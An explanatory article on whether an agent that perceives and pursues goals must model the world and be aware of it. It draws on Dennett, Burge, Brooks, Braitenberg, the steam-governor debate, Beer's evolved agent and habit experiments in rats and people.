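# Must an agent that perceives and pursues goals model the world and be aware of it?

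## What perceiving, pursuing a goal, modelling and being aware mean

A room thermostat measures the temperature and switches a boiler on or off until the room reaches the temperature on the dial. Animals, people and many computer programs also take in information about their surroundings and act in ways that tend to bring about some outcome. Philosophers, psychologists, control engineers and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a system that does this needs a model of the world, and whether it needs to be aware of anything.

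In an older thermostat, a strip of two bonded metals bends as it cools and closes a switch that turns on the boiler. As the room warms, the strip straightens and the switch opens. Like a person who has to keep a house warm through the winter, the thermostat has a way of sensing the cold, a way of acting on it and a target, and it will often hold the target more steadily than the person would. But if the boiler breaks down, the thermostat's switch closes and stays closed, with no effect. The person, who also feels cold, lights a fire, borrows a heater or phones a plumber, and may already have stacked firewood in October.

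In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett was willing for the sake of argument to credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett then took most of this back, because the device has no concept of heat or of boilers, and the same mechanism, with a different sensor and output, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett next imagined giving the thermostat more abilities one at a time, such as an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the same control system could do and makes its internal states more definitely about heat and about this room. Dennett found "no magic moment" in the series at which a real representation of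 the world first appears. On this view, thermostats and people differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding the inside of a thermostat helps very little in understanding the inside of a person.

### Agents, policies and goals

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. They offer this definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They even apply it to a clock, which has no input. It is more convenient to define an agent slightly more narrowly, as a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in ways that tend to bring about some outcome. This definition still covers a thermostat but no longer covers a clock. An agent's policy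 is the rule that maps what it has observed, together with its goal, to its next action. A thermostat's policy, for example, is to close the switch when the temperature is below the set point and open it otherwise.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define these ideas mathematically in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, $P_{ss'}(a)$, which gives the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. A goal is a set of target conditions that the agent must meet immediately, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

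An agent can pursue a goal in this sense without representing that goal internally in any form. Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that the goals may simply describe the standard a designer uses to judge the agent. The thermostat's dial sets a temperature, but no part of the device represents a comfortable household.

Some philosophers require more than this for pursuing a goal. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes the unity condition, which allows us to explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only when doing so groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water does not meet the condition. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, as in a thermostat, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal finds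 food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and these episodes have in common only that each tends to end in a meal. The person with the broken boiler resembles this second animal. Bennett accepts that meeting the condition is a matter of degree but thinks that some things, including thermostats, do not qualify at all.

### Registering a signal and perceiving an object

"Perceive" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a system perceives if its internal state varies with something outside it, as the bend of a metal strip varies with temperature. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge calls this the mere registration of information. He reserves "perception" for the strong sense, in which a state represents particular things in the environment as being a certain way and can therefore misrepresent them.

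The argument depends on the fact that, in every visual system, the pattern of light on the retina does not determine what caused it. A small box nearby and a large box further off, for example, can produce the same image. Vision still produces one interpretation, usually the right one, and Burge explains perception in terms of the abilities that make this possible, which psychologists call perceptual constancies. We see a plate as round although its image is an ellipse, and a wall as white although it is in shadow. Burge holds that such constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. It is not obvious that they are sufficient, though, because a digital camera that corrects for yellow lamplight does something similar.

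Burge does not forbid us from saying that the thermostat is also wrong when, for example, sunlight falls on it and it leaves a cold room unheated. His objection is that these conditions of accuracy are trivial, because the temperature of the strip already explains everything the strip does, and saying that it misrepresents the room adds nothing. Other philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, have tried to ground error in biology, so that a sensory state is accurate when it helps an organism do what evolution selected it to do. Burge replies that being accurate is not the same as being useful. For example, an animal whose predator detector goes off too often might be fitter as a result, if the false alarms also keep the animal strong and agile.

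Dennett's view that the differences are gradual is hard to reconcile with Burge's view that there is a "cut in nature", but how each view affects the question matters more here. If we use "perceive" in Burge's sense, an agent that perceives already represents objects in its surroundings, so the definition gives part of the answer about models. The question is fully open only if we use "perceive" in the weak sense, in which an agent need only register something.

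### Four grades of having a model

The term "world model" is at least as ambiguous. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, notes that in computer vision it often means a program that generates video, whereas in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) it means learned knowledge of how actions change the situation. People can argue for a long time about whether an agent "has a model" because they mean different things by the phrase. We can separate four grades of world model, from the least demanding to the most.

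In the least demanding sense, an agent models the world if its behaviour carries information about the world. Suppose a householder, by trial and error, sets a timer to start the boiler at five in January and at a quarter past six in April. Anyone who reads the timer and knows when the family gets up can work out something about how quickly the house warms, even though no part of the timer represents the house.

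A state representation is something inside the agent that stands for how the world is now. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of an automated taxi behind an older car. A single camera frame may not show whether the red lights ahead are brake lights, so the taxi keeps the previous frame and checks whether two lights have come on together. To change lanes, it has to keep track of cars it cannot currently see. A state representation can be very detailed and still contain nothing about consequences, just as a photograph of a chessboard shows where every piece stands but not how a knight moves.

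A predictive world model supplies what the photograph lacks: it says what would follow from each action in each situation. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) puts the difference in symbols. The state is $S_t$, and the dynamics are the function $f$ in $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)$, which takes the present state and an action and returns the next state. Where outcomes are uncertain, Richens and colleagues count as a world model any approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ to the true transition function whose error stays within a bound:

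$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \epsilon$$

The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses that a world model is neither a perfect simulator nor a complete inventory of reality, and treats support for useful planning as one test of its quality. An agent can have a world model without a component built to hold it. If someone could work out from the agent's choices, across enough different goals, what each action would lead to, then the agent has an implicit model, which an investigator can recover from its behaviour or its internals. The timer falls well short of this because its settings reveal only a fact or two about one house.

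The most demanding grade is a predictive world model that the agent uses to plan. For example, a heating controller might work in half-hour steps, with a model that predicts how the boiler affects a room at 18 degrees. With the boiler on, the room has a 0.9 probability of reaching 19 degrees within the half-hour and otherwise stays at 18, where it also stays with the boiler off. The goal is to reach 19 degrees by seven o'clock with a probability of at least 0.95. Starting at half past six gives a probability of 0.9, which is too low. Starting at six allows two attempts, which both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability of success is therefore 0.99, so the controller starts at six. If the owner accepted a probability of 0.85, the controller could use the same model to choose half past six without learning anything new.

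An agent can have a model of the world without planning with it. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a "model-based reflex agent" that uses knowledge of how traffic moves to keep track of cars it can't see, then chooses its action by a fixed rule, such as braking when the car in front brakes. The agent uses its model to work out where things are, but not to predict what would happen if it acted differently. Richens and colleagues likewise warn that their proof establishes that a policy encodes a model but leaves open whether the agent plans with it.

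Behaviour on a single task does not reveal which grade an agent has reached. The blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in which two programs play noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations of the game, and the other looks up each position in a giant table of moves. They make identical moves, and differences appear only when something changes, for instance when new rules make the table out of date.

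The related terms "model-based" and "model-free" describe how an agent learns and chooses. Many reinforcement learning systems keep a value function, a stored estimate of how much future reward to expect from a situation or an action. As Hester and Stone explain, model-free methods update these values directly from experience, while model-based methods use experience to learn a model of the domain and then update the values by planning over that model. A model-free taxi that has learned to brake at a certain distance on dry roads needs experience of wet roads before its values change, whereas a model-based taxi can revise its model's estimate of how well the brakes work in rain and so change every decision that depends on braking. Because "model-free" describes the learning method, a system that learned this way may still have formed an implicit model, and one would have to examine the system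 to find out.

### Two senses of awareness

"Aware" has two meanings that are even less related to each other. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Feeling cold in the unheated house is an example. Situational awareness is an agent's usable knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, which it can have whether or not it feels anything.

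An agent that perceives, even in Burge's strong sense, may or may not have experiences. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge says that much of perception happens unconsciously. He also distinguishes what a person perceives from what the experience is like. Two people can both see a fire engine as red even if red looks different to each of them. In his view, seeing it *as red* depends on a history of causal interactions with red things, while the quality of the experience depends mainly on the state of the brain.

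Two everyday cases show that phenomenal consciousness and situational awareness are different concepts. A networked heating controller may store its own model number, the room it serves, the charge in its backup battery and whether it has lost its internet connection, and it may fall back on a saved schedule when the connection drops. This is a minimal form of situational awareness, but hardly anyone supposes that the controller experiences being offline. A forty-five-year-old who dreams of being a child again, late for an exam and unable to find the room, feels vivid dread but has no usable knowledge of being forty-five, asleep and in bed. These cases don't establish whether a far more capable system could have phenomenal consciousness without situational awareness, or the reverse.

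Situational awareness is also more clearly related to the grades of model than phenomenal consciousness is. A world model may or may not include a self-model, a part that represents the agent itself. Route-planning software can predict how long each road will take without representing the computer it runs on. An agent that has to allow for its own failing battery needs some representation of itself, or at least behaviour that serves the same purpose.

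### The separate questions

These distinctions divide the question of whether an agent must model the world and be aware of it into several questions, which could have different answers.

- Does pursuing a goal require a model at all, and of which grade? Rodney Brooks built robots on the principle that the world is its own best model, while theorems from cybernetics and machine learning appear to point the other way.
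- If some goals require a model, which ones? Keeping a room at 19 degrees may make different demands from carrying out any of a thousand instructions with many steps each. At the far end is the myopic agent, which is competent only at goals that its very next action settles.
- Is awareness necessary, and in which sense? An argument that a capable agent must represent its own situation would not by itself show that the agent has experiences.
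- Does the danger that a system poses to people depend on its having a world model, or awareness, or neither?
- Must an agent model other agents? Somebody who shares a house with a person who keeps opening the windows can try to predict when that person will next want fresh air, or can just turn up the heating whenever it gets cold. Prediction of the first kind uses an agent model, a representation of another agent's goals, beliefs or habits. If AI systems can manage without agent models, their designers face a further choice about whether to keep them from modelling people.

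## Goal pursuit without an internal model

In the 1980s most designers of mobile robots had the robot sense the room, update a map, compute a plan on the map and then carry out the plan. If somebody moved a chair while the computer was still planning, the plan was wrong before the robot had moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that explicit models get in the way of the simpler kinds of intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. His better-known wording is from *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), where he wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know, and that a robot need only sense it in the right way and often enough.

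### Robots built in layers

The usual design divided a robot's work into functions such as vision, mapping and planning, none of which could move the robot by itself. Brooks divided the work into behaviours, each of which connected sensors to motors and did something useful alone. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of behaviours. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance. The sum of these forces set Allen's direction, so it stayed in the middle of a room until someone approached, then moved away. The next layer picked a random heading about every ten seconds and added it to the forces, so the robot wandered without bumping into things. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. Brooks could add each layer without rewriting the ones beneath it.

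Two toy cars named Tom and Jerry ran a similar program on a single chip of 256 logic gates. They followed moving objects and stayed a little way behind them, although neither car had a rule about following distance. One behaviour drove the car towards whatever moved, and another stopped it when something came too close.

Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around the MIT laboratory, found drinks cans on desks and carried them off. It used 30 infrared sensors to avoid obstacles, a laser scanner to find the cans and an arm to pick them up. Herbert had no internal plan such as "find a desk, find a can, reach, grasp, go back", and its behaviours did not send messages to one another. When the laser detected a can-like shape, one behaviour turned the robot to face it. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped, for whatever reason. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam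 between them, and once the hand held something, the arm drew back. Each step left the world in a state that triggered the next. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert would carry on from there, whereas a robot following a plan might have kept looking for the can on the desk.

Herbert is an agent, but nothing in it predicts what reaching or grasping will do. Instead, its builders predicted that a stationary Herbert would usually be facing a can, and they wired the arm accordingly. Like the householder's timer, the wiring carries some information about the world, which makes it a model of the least demanding grade. It also limits the robot to one job in one kind of place.

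Brooks also argued from evolution. By the dates he used, single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old and insects about 450 million, while people invented agriculture only 19,000 years ago. He inferred that moving about and staying alive are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an organism can do both. One could equally infer that progress sped up once there were symbols to reason with. Brooks answered this objection by saying that robots built around symbols were performing worse than his own. Even if he was right about which abilities are harder, the easier ones might still need a model.

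His emphasis on sensing still has defenders. In *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess*, Tellex and Watkins (2026) point out that classical chess programs received the state of the board as input. A robot has to find out the state of its surroundings for itself, and they argue that the actions it takes to gather information are key to its success.

### Two crossed wires

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines simple enough for anyone to understand completely. One of them has a light sensor on each side of its nose and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, which turns faster the more light the sensor receives.

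Suppose that a lamp stands ahead and to the left. The left sensor is nearer to it and gives the larger signal. Because the wires cross, as the robotics course text *Ch6 Braitenberg Vehicles* explains, the right motor receives that signal and turns faster than the left one, so the vehicle veers left, towards the lamp. If $s_L$ and $s_R$ are the two sensor readings, $k$ is the wheel speed that one unit of signal produces and $d$ is the distance between the wheels, then the rate of turning to the left is

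$$T = \frac{k\,(s_L - s_R)}{d}$$

If the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4, each unit adds one centimetre per second to a wheel's speed, and the wheels are ten centimetres apart, the vehicle turns left at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. As it turns to face the lamp, the readings become equal and the turning stops. If it turns too far, the right sensor receives more light, $T$ becomes negative and the vehicle turns back. It therefore drives towards the lamp, speeding up as the light gets stronger, and hits it. Uncrossing the wires reverses the sign of $T$, so the vehicle turns away from the lamp. If the wires are uncrossed and light slows the motors instead, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it.

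Braitenberg gave these behaviours names such as aggression, fear and love, partly to show how readily we use such words for machines we built ourselves from a few parts. The formula is the vehicle's whole policy. The vehicle has no memory, so it can't steer towards the lamp once someone puts a box in front of it, and vehicles of this kind easily get stuck in corners. It also fails Bennett's unity condition, because a difference in light explains every turn and a desire for light explains nothing further. Still, it reaches lamps from many starting points without a state representation, let alone a prediction.

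### The dispute over the steam governor

Braitenberg's vehicles were thought experiments, but the philosopher Tim van Gelder, in "What might cognition be, if not computation?" (1995), based a similar argument on a device that had been used in factories. A steam engine has to turn at a steady speed even though the steam pressure and the load keep changing. Van Gelder first imagined how a modern engineer might use a computer to keep the speed steady. The program would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed and how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. It would perform these steps in a fixed order, using numbers that represent speed and pressure.

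James Watt solved the problem with a spindle geared to the flywheel. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and swing outwards as it spins faster. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so that rising arms close the valve and falling arms open it. If $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and $\omega$ the speed of the engine, the arms obey

$$\ddot{\theta} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\dot{\theta}$$

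where $n$ is the gear ratio, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is friction. Meanwhile $\omega$ depends on $\theta$ through the valve. There are no separate stages of measuring, comparing and correcting, only two quantities that continuously change each other. Van Gelder concluded that the governor controls the engine without representing anything. He did not think that a governor has a mind, but he thought that cognition might work more like a governor than like a computer. Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, put this in the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis.

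The obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. At a steady speed, the equation gives $\cos\theta = g/(l n^2\omega^2)$. Arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 66 degrees when it turns 66 times a minute. A scale painted beside the arms would therefore show the engine's speed.

Van Gelder had several answers to this, and the philosopher William Bechtel replied to each. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel (1998) holds that a representation needs something to stand in for and something that uses it. In Watt's governor, the angle of the arms stands in for the speed of the flywheel, and the valve linkage uses that angle. Watt added the arms because the speed of a wheel cannot open a valve directly.

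Van Gelder observed that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. According to Bechtel, they describe representations without using the word when they say that the arms rise as the wheel speeds up and that this closes the valve. Van Gelder also argued that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, since he also requires that something use the representation. Van Gelder added that arm angle and engine speed are not even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. But representations can be late or mistaken, as a newspaper can. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that arm angle and engine speed each determine the other at every moment, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why something could not stand in for a thing and also help to change it.

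I think Bechtel has the better of this exchange, but only because he asks so little of a representation.

If someone props the governor's arms up with a stick while the engine slows, the valve stays closed. Bechtel can call this a misrepresentation of the speed. Burge would presumably reply, as he does about the thermostat, that the angle of the arms already explains the valve's position. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a post on a psychology blog that had long favoured van Gelder's argument, concedes that Bechtel may be right about the governor. It adds that the same definition fits the patterns of light and sound that reach an animal, which are specific to events in the world and let the animal act appropriately. On that reading, an animal depends on representations outside its body.

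It is just as easy to describe the governor in other ways. In active inference, a theory of the brain, organisms act to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. Baltieri (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, described the governor in these terms, treating the predictions as part of the observer's description. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Even a doorstop can be interpreted this way, as having beliefs that never change.

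The angle of the arms represents at most the engine's current speed. Nothing in the governor represents what would happen if the valve opened further, so even if Bechtel is right, the governor has a state representation but no predictive world model. It also regulates speed less well than the usual story suggests. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* points out that it does not keep the speed constant. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. For that, the arms have to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly.

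### What Beer found inside an evolved agent

A governor senses one quantity and moves one valve. The computer scientist Randall Beer wanted an example closer to cognition that was still small enough to analyse in full. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, studied a simulated agent that slides from side to side while objects fall towards it. It has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Its eye consists of seven rays, which respond more strongly the nearer an object is. Its nervous system has 14 neurons: seven for the rays, five in between and two for the motors. The state $s_i$ of each neuron changes according to

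$$\tau_i \dot{s}_i = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j + b_j)\big) + I_i$$

where $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, $g_j$ and $b_j$ adjust that neuron's sensitivity, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function and $I_i$ is the input from the eye. Because the states take time to change, what the agent does depends partly on what it sensed a moment ago.

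Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the connections. It varied them and kept the networks whose agents ended up closest to circles and furthest from diamonds. Half of the 14 runs produced an agent that scored above 90%. The best agent, after 80 generations, scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used during evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

This agent first centres an object in its field of view and then scans back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the swings shrink until the agent is directly underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent makes a large move away. To find out what the agent was responding to, Beer removed the diamond's corners in different combinations. The corner pointing at the agent made almost no difference, but a single corner at either side was enough to make the agent move away. The agent was mostly distinguishing objects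 by width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and with many other shapes the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33.

Beer then looked for the parts that did this. He found no circle detector, no corner detector and no combination of neurons that stood for width. The same neurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. He also could not find a moment of decision. When he swapped a circle for a diamond in mid-fall, the agent's commitment to catching came and went until late in the trial. When he held the objects still close to the agent, it centred the diamond and avoided the circle, the reverse of its normal behaviour. The discrimination therefore depends on the fall of the object as well as on the network. Beer could still explain it well enough to correctly predict that cutting a particular connection at a particular moment would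 make the agent avoid circles.

The result is good evidence that an agent can sort objects into two categories without a part that represents either one. Such tasks may not even require memory. *Reactive Agents and Perceptual Ambiguity* reports that agents without internal state also learned to categorise objects when the same sensory input required different responses. An agent can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by moving to a position from which the objects look different.

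Beer's agent is weaker evidence about minds in general. Beer studied one 14-neuron network on one task, and he thought no such example could refute the idea of representation, because the word is too malleable. Researchers have since found internal models in much larger networks that nobody trained to have them. In a commentary on Beer's agent, Clark (2004) imagined a human child doing the catching in a video game, and asked whether we can ignore the special role that some factors seem to play in intelligent behaviour. A child told to catch the diamonds instead can do so on the next turn, whereas Beer would have to evolve his agent again.

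### Organisms that act without perceiving

Unlike an evolved program, which has the goal its designer scored it on, the simple organisms that Burge discusses in *Origins of Objectivity* have goals that no designer chose. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating its hair-like cilia in a coordinated way. Burge counts this as action because the whole organism does it, unlike the digestion inside it. But he does not think a paramecium perceives anything, since it lacks perceptual constancies and only registers stimuli such as chemicals and contact. In Burge's view, agency came before perception in evolution.

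A bacterium such as *E. coli* needs very little machinery to find food. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. Its receptors in effect compare the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the bacterium drifts towards the source without sensing which direction it is in.

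For Burge, the goals of such organisms come from their natures. A paramecium, for instance, must feed to live, and it can feed well or badly without any idea of food. The vehicle that hits the lamp has succeeded only by the standard of its builder or an observer. So Burge can say that a paramecium, unlike a thermostat, has goals of its own, without saying that it represents them. Philosophers who ground representation in biological function may reply that the bacterium's chemical state represents an improvement in its surroundings. But this state carries information only about what has just happened to the bacterium, not about what would happen if it swam elsewhere.

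### Problems that are hungry for representation

The governor is always connected to its flywheel, and Beer's agent always has a falling object to respond to. In "Doing without representing?" (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that such examples leave out the problems that had led people to posit representations. They call a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent or merely possible, or properties too abstract to have a common physical sign. Stolen bicycles, for example, reflect light just as other bicycles do, so no sensor could pick them out directly.

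A robot vacuum cleaner can follow a wall without an internal model because everything it needs to respond to is beside it at the time. It can steer towards the wall when its side sensor reads more than ten centimetres and away from it when the sensor reads less. At an outside corner the reading jumps, so the robot turns towards the side where the wall was and soon meets the next stretch.

Returning to a hidden cache is harder. Suppose a jay buries an acorn under an oak one year and under a birch the next, and cannot see or smell where the acorn is when it returns. If it goes to the right tree both times, something inside it must differ between the two occasions. Beer accepts that internal state is necessary here but denies that it is a representation, since every physical system has internal states. Bechtel's definition would count the jay's state as a representation, because it stands in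 for the acorn's position and the bird uses it to steer. It seems more useful to ask what else the bird can do with the state. If the state only sends the bird to the oak, it resembles a delayed reflex. If the bird can also use it to choose the nearer of two caches, or to stay away while a rival is watching the tree, it is much more like a record of where the food is. None of these uses requires the bird to predict the results of actions it hasn't tried.

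An agent can sometimes take a route it has never tried without making such a prediction. A desert ant that has wandered 30 metres east and then 40 metres north can run the 50 metres straight back to its nest over ground it has never crossed. It keeps a running total of how far it has gone in each direction, and this total is a state representation of where the nest lies. But when a commuter learns that the usual bridge is closed, knowing the direction of the office does not help in deciding which of several unfamiliar combinations of streets leads to another bridge. Unless the commuter tries them one by one or follows signs, choosing well requires information about where each street would lead.

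Enactivists understand cognition as the skilled activity of a living creature in its surroundings. They reply that the past can change how a creature responds now without leaving behind anything that is true or false of the past. The enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that content which can be true or false arrives only with language and shared social practices, so a commuter may have it while a jay does not. Enactivists also point out that people often deal with absent things by making them present, with a street map or a ribbon tied to a tree, so the problem becomes more like following a wall.

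The point about maps and ribbons is right, but it doesn't cover a commuter who picks a good detour without a map to look at. The point about content does little to rule out predictive models. If the commuter's brain contains information about where each street leads, and the commuter's choices depend on it, then the commuter has a predictive world model, even if that information can't be true or false.

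In Brooks's laboratory, Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that had to travel to places chosen by a person. Toto followed walls and created a small behaviour for each landmark it met, linked to the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the links, and Toto set off in the direction from which the signal had reached its current position by the shortest route. The links recorded which landmark Toto would reach by travelling in a given direction from another. Together they formed a small predictive world model, spread across the behaviours that used it, although Toto had no central map and no planner to inspect one.

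## Habits and goal-directed actions in animals and people

When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, it presses again. It may press because it knows that pressing produces food and it wants the food, or only because earlier pellets strengthened its tendency to press when it sees the lever. A rat that knows what pressing does has a small predictive world model, whereas a strengthened tendency involves no prediction. Both rats would press in the same way, so psychologists tell them apart by changing something and seeing whether the pressing changes too.

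Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends both on what the animal knows the action causes and on how much the animal now wants the result. A habit is a response that a familiar stimulus triggers regardless of the result's current value. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for each half of the definition. In contingency degradation, the experimenter changes what the action causes, for instance by making a lever press prevent food from arriving. In outcome devaluation, pressing still produces the same food, but the experimenter makes the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. Goal-directed pressing should drop off in both tests, while habitual pressing should largely continue.

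Passing the devaluation test requires a model. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that spoiling the food can directly reduce pressing only if the rat knows that pressing leads to that food and can use how much it now values the food to decide whether to press. A goal-directed agent in the psychologists' sense therefore has a model by definition. The model may be very small, though, since a rat can pass when all it knows about the box is that pressing the lever produces a pellet.

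### Rats in a maze and at a lever

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran an early experiment of this kind in 1930, in a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. Each rat went through the maze once a day, and entering a blind alley counted as an error. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer errors. Another group found nothing for ten days and kept entering blind alleys. On the eleventh day these rats found food too, and on the twelfth, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they did as well as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout while wandering about but had had no reason to use it, which psychologists call latent learning.

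A simple model-free learner would not behave like this. It stores a value for each turn, and without food all the values stay at zero. The food on day eleven raises the value of the last turn before the goal box, the next day's run raises the value of the turn before that, and so on. At one run a day, it would take about two weeks for the value of the correct turn at the first junction to rise.

The experiment does not show unequivocally, however, that learning needs no reinforcement. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, lists the claim that such experiments do show this among the books' errors. Getting out of the maze may have been a mild reward, for example. If so, the rats could have been learning the right turns through model-free learning all along, and the food only made them stop dawdling.

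Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, left less room for this kind of doubt. Their hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session, so the rats met both in the same place. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again without delivering any food, so no rat could learn during the test that pressing produced a food it now found disgusting. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

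### Nine disappointing presses

This result is hard to explain without a model. Suppose pressing the lever has a stored value of 10, and pulling a chain for a different food is worth 4. The lever's food then becomes worthless. A model-based learner works out the value of pressing from what pressing produces, gets zero, and pulls the chain at the next opportunity.

A model-free learner has only the number 10, with no record that food was the reason for it. It can correct the number only by pressing and being disappointed. After each press it applies the rule

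$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

where $Q$ is the stored value, $r$ is the reward it has just received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $r = 0$, each press leaves 90% of the previous value. After eight presses the value is 4.3, which is still above 4. After nine it is $10 \times 0.9^9$, or about 3.9, and the learner finally turns to the chain.

Adams and Dickinson's rats got no food during the test, whichever food had made them ill. In a model-free learner, the stored value of pressing would therefore have fallen at the same rate in both groups. But one group pressed less than the other, so the rats must have known something about which food the lever produced.

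Rats do not always act on this knowledge. In later experiments, rats that had pressed the lever many more times went on pressing for food they no longer wanted. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) recount in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that brain damage can disrupt goal-directed control and habit separately. Damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stops rats from adjusting when the food loses its value. After damage to a neighbouring part, rats keep adjusting even when overtrained. A rat's lever press can thus depend on a model at one stage of training but not at a later one.

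### Failures to produce habits in people

Only one experiment, published by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. De Wit's group tried to produce the same effect five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time. Most people would expect the effect to apply to them as well as to animals, since many have driven to their old office after changing jobs.

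| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing foot pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Disconnected electrode |
| Pressing foot pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removed earpiece |
| Pressing keys to win pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | "Stock market crash" in which some coins began to cost points |
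| Pressing keys for M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | Eating one snack until it was no longer pleasant |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | Eating one snack until it was no longer pleasant |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value than for the other, but they still responded for it to some extent, especially in the two snack experiments. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74% on the side with the disconnected electrode and by 2% on the other. Longer training did not reliably change this pattern in any of the experiments. The noise experiment came closest to showing a change, but the people with the most training were no more rigid than those with the least.

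De Wit and colleagues offer several possible explanations for these null results. The rats that formed habits usually had one lever and one kind of food, and rats that can choose between two responses tend to stay goal-directed even after long training. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have stressed them. Three days may also be too short, since a diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. Or people may form habits as readily as rats but override them when they are paying attention. This would explain why patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who seem to have weaker goal-directed control, do worse on such tests.

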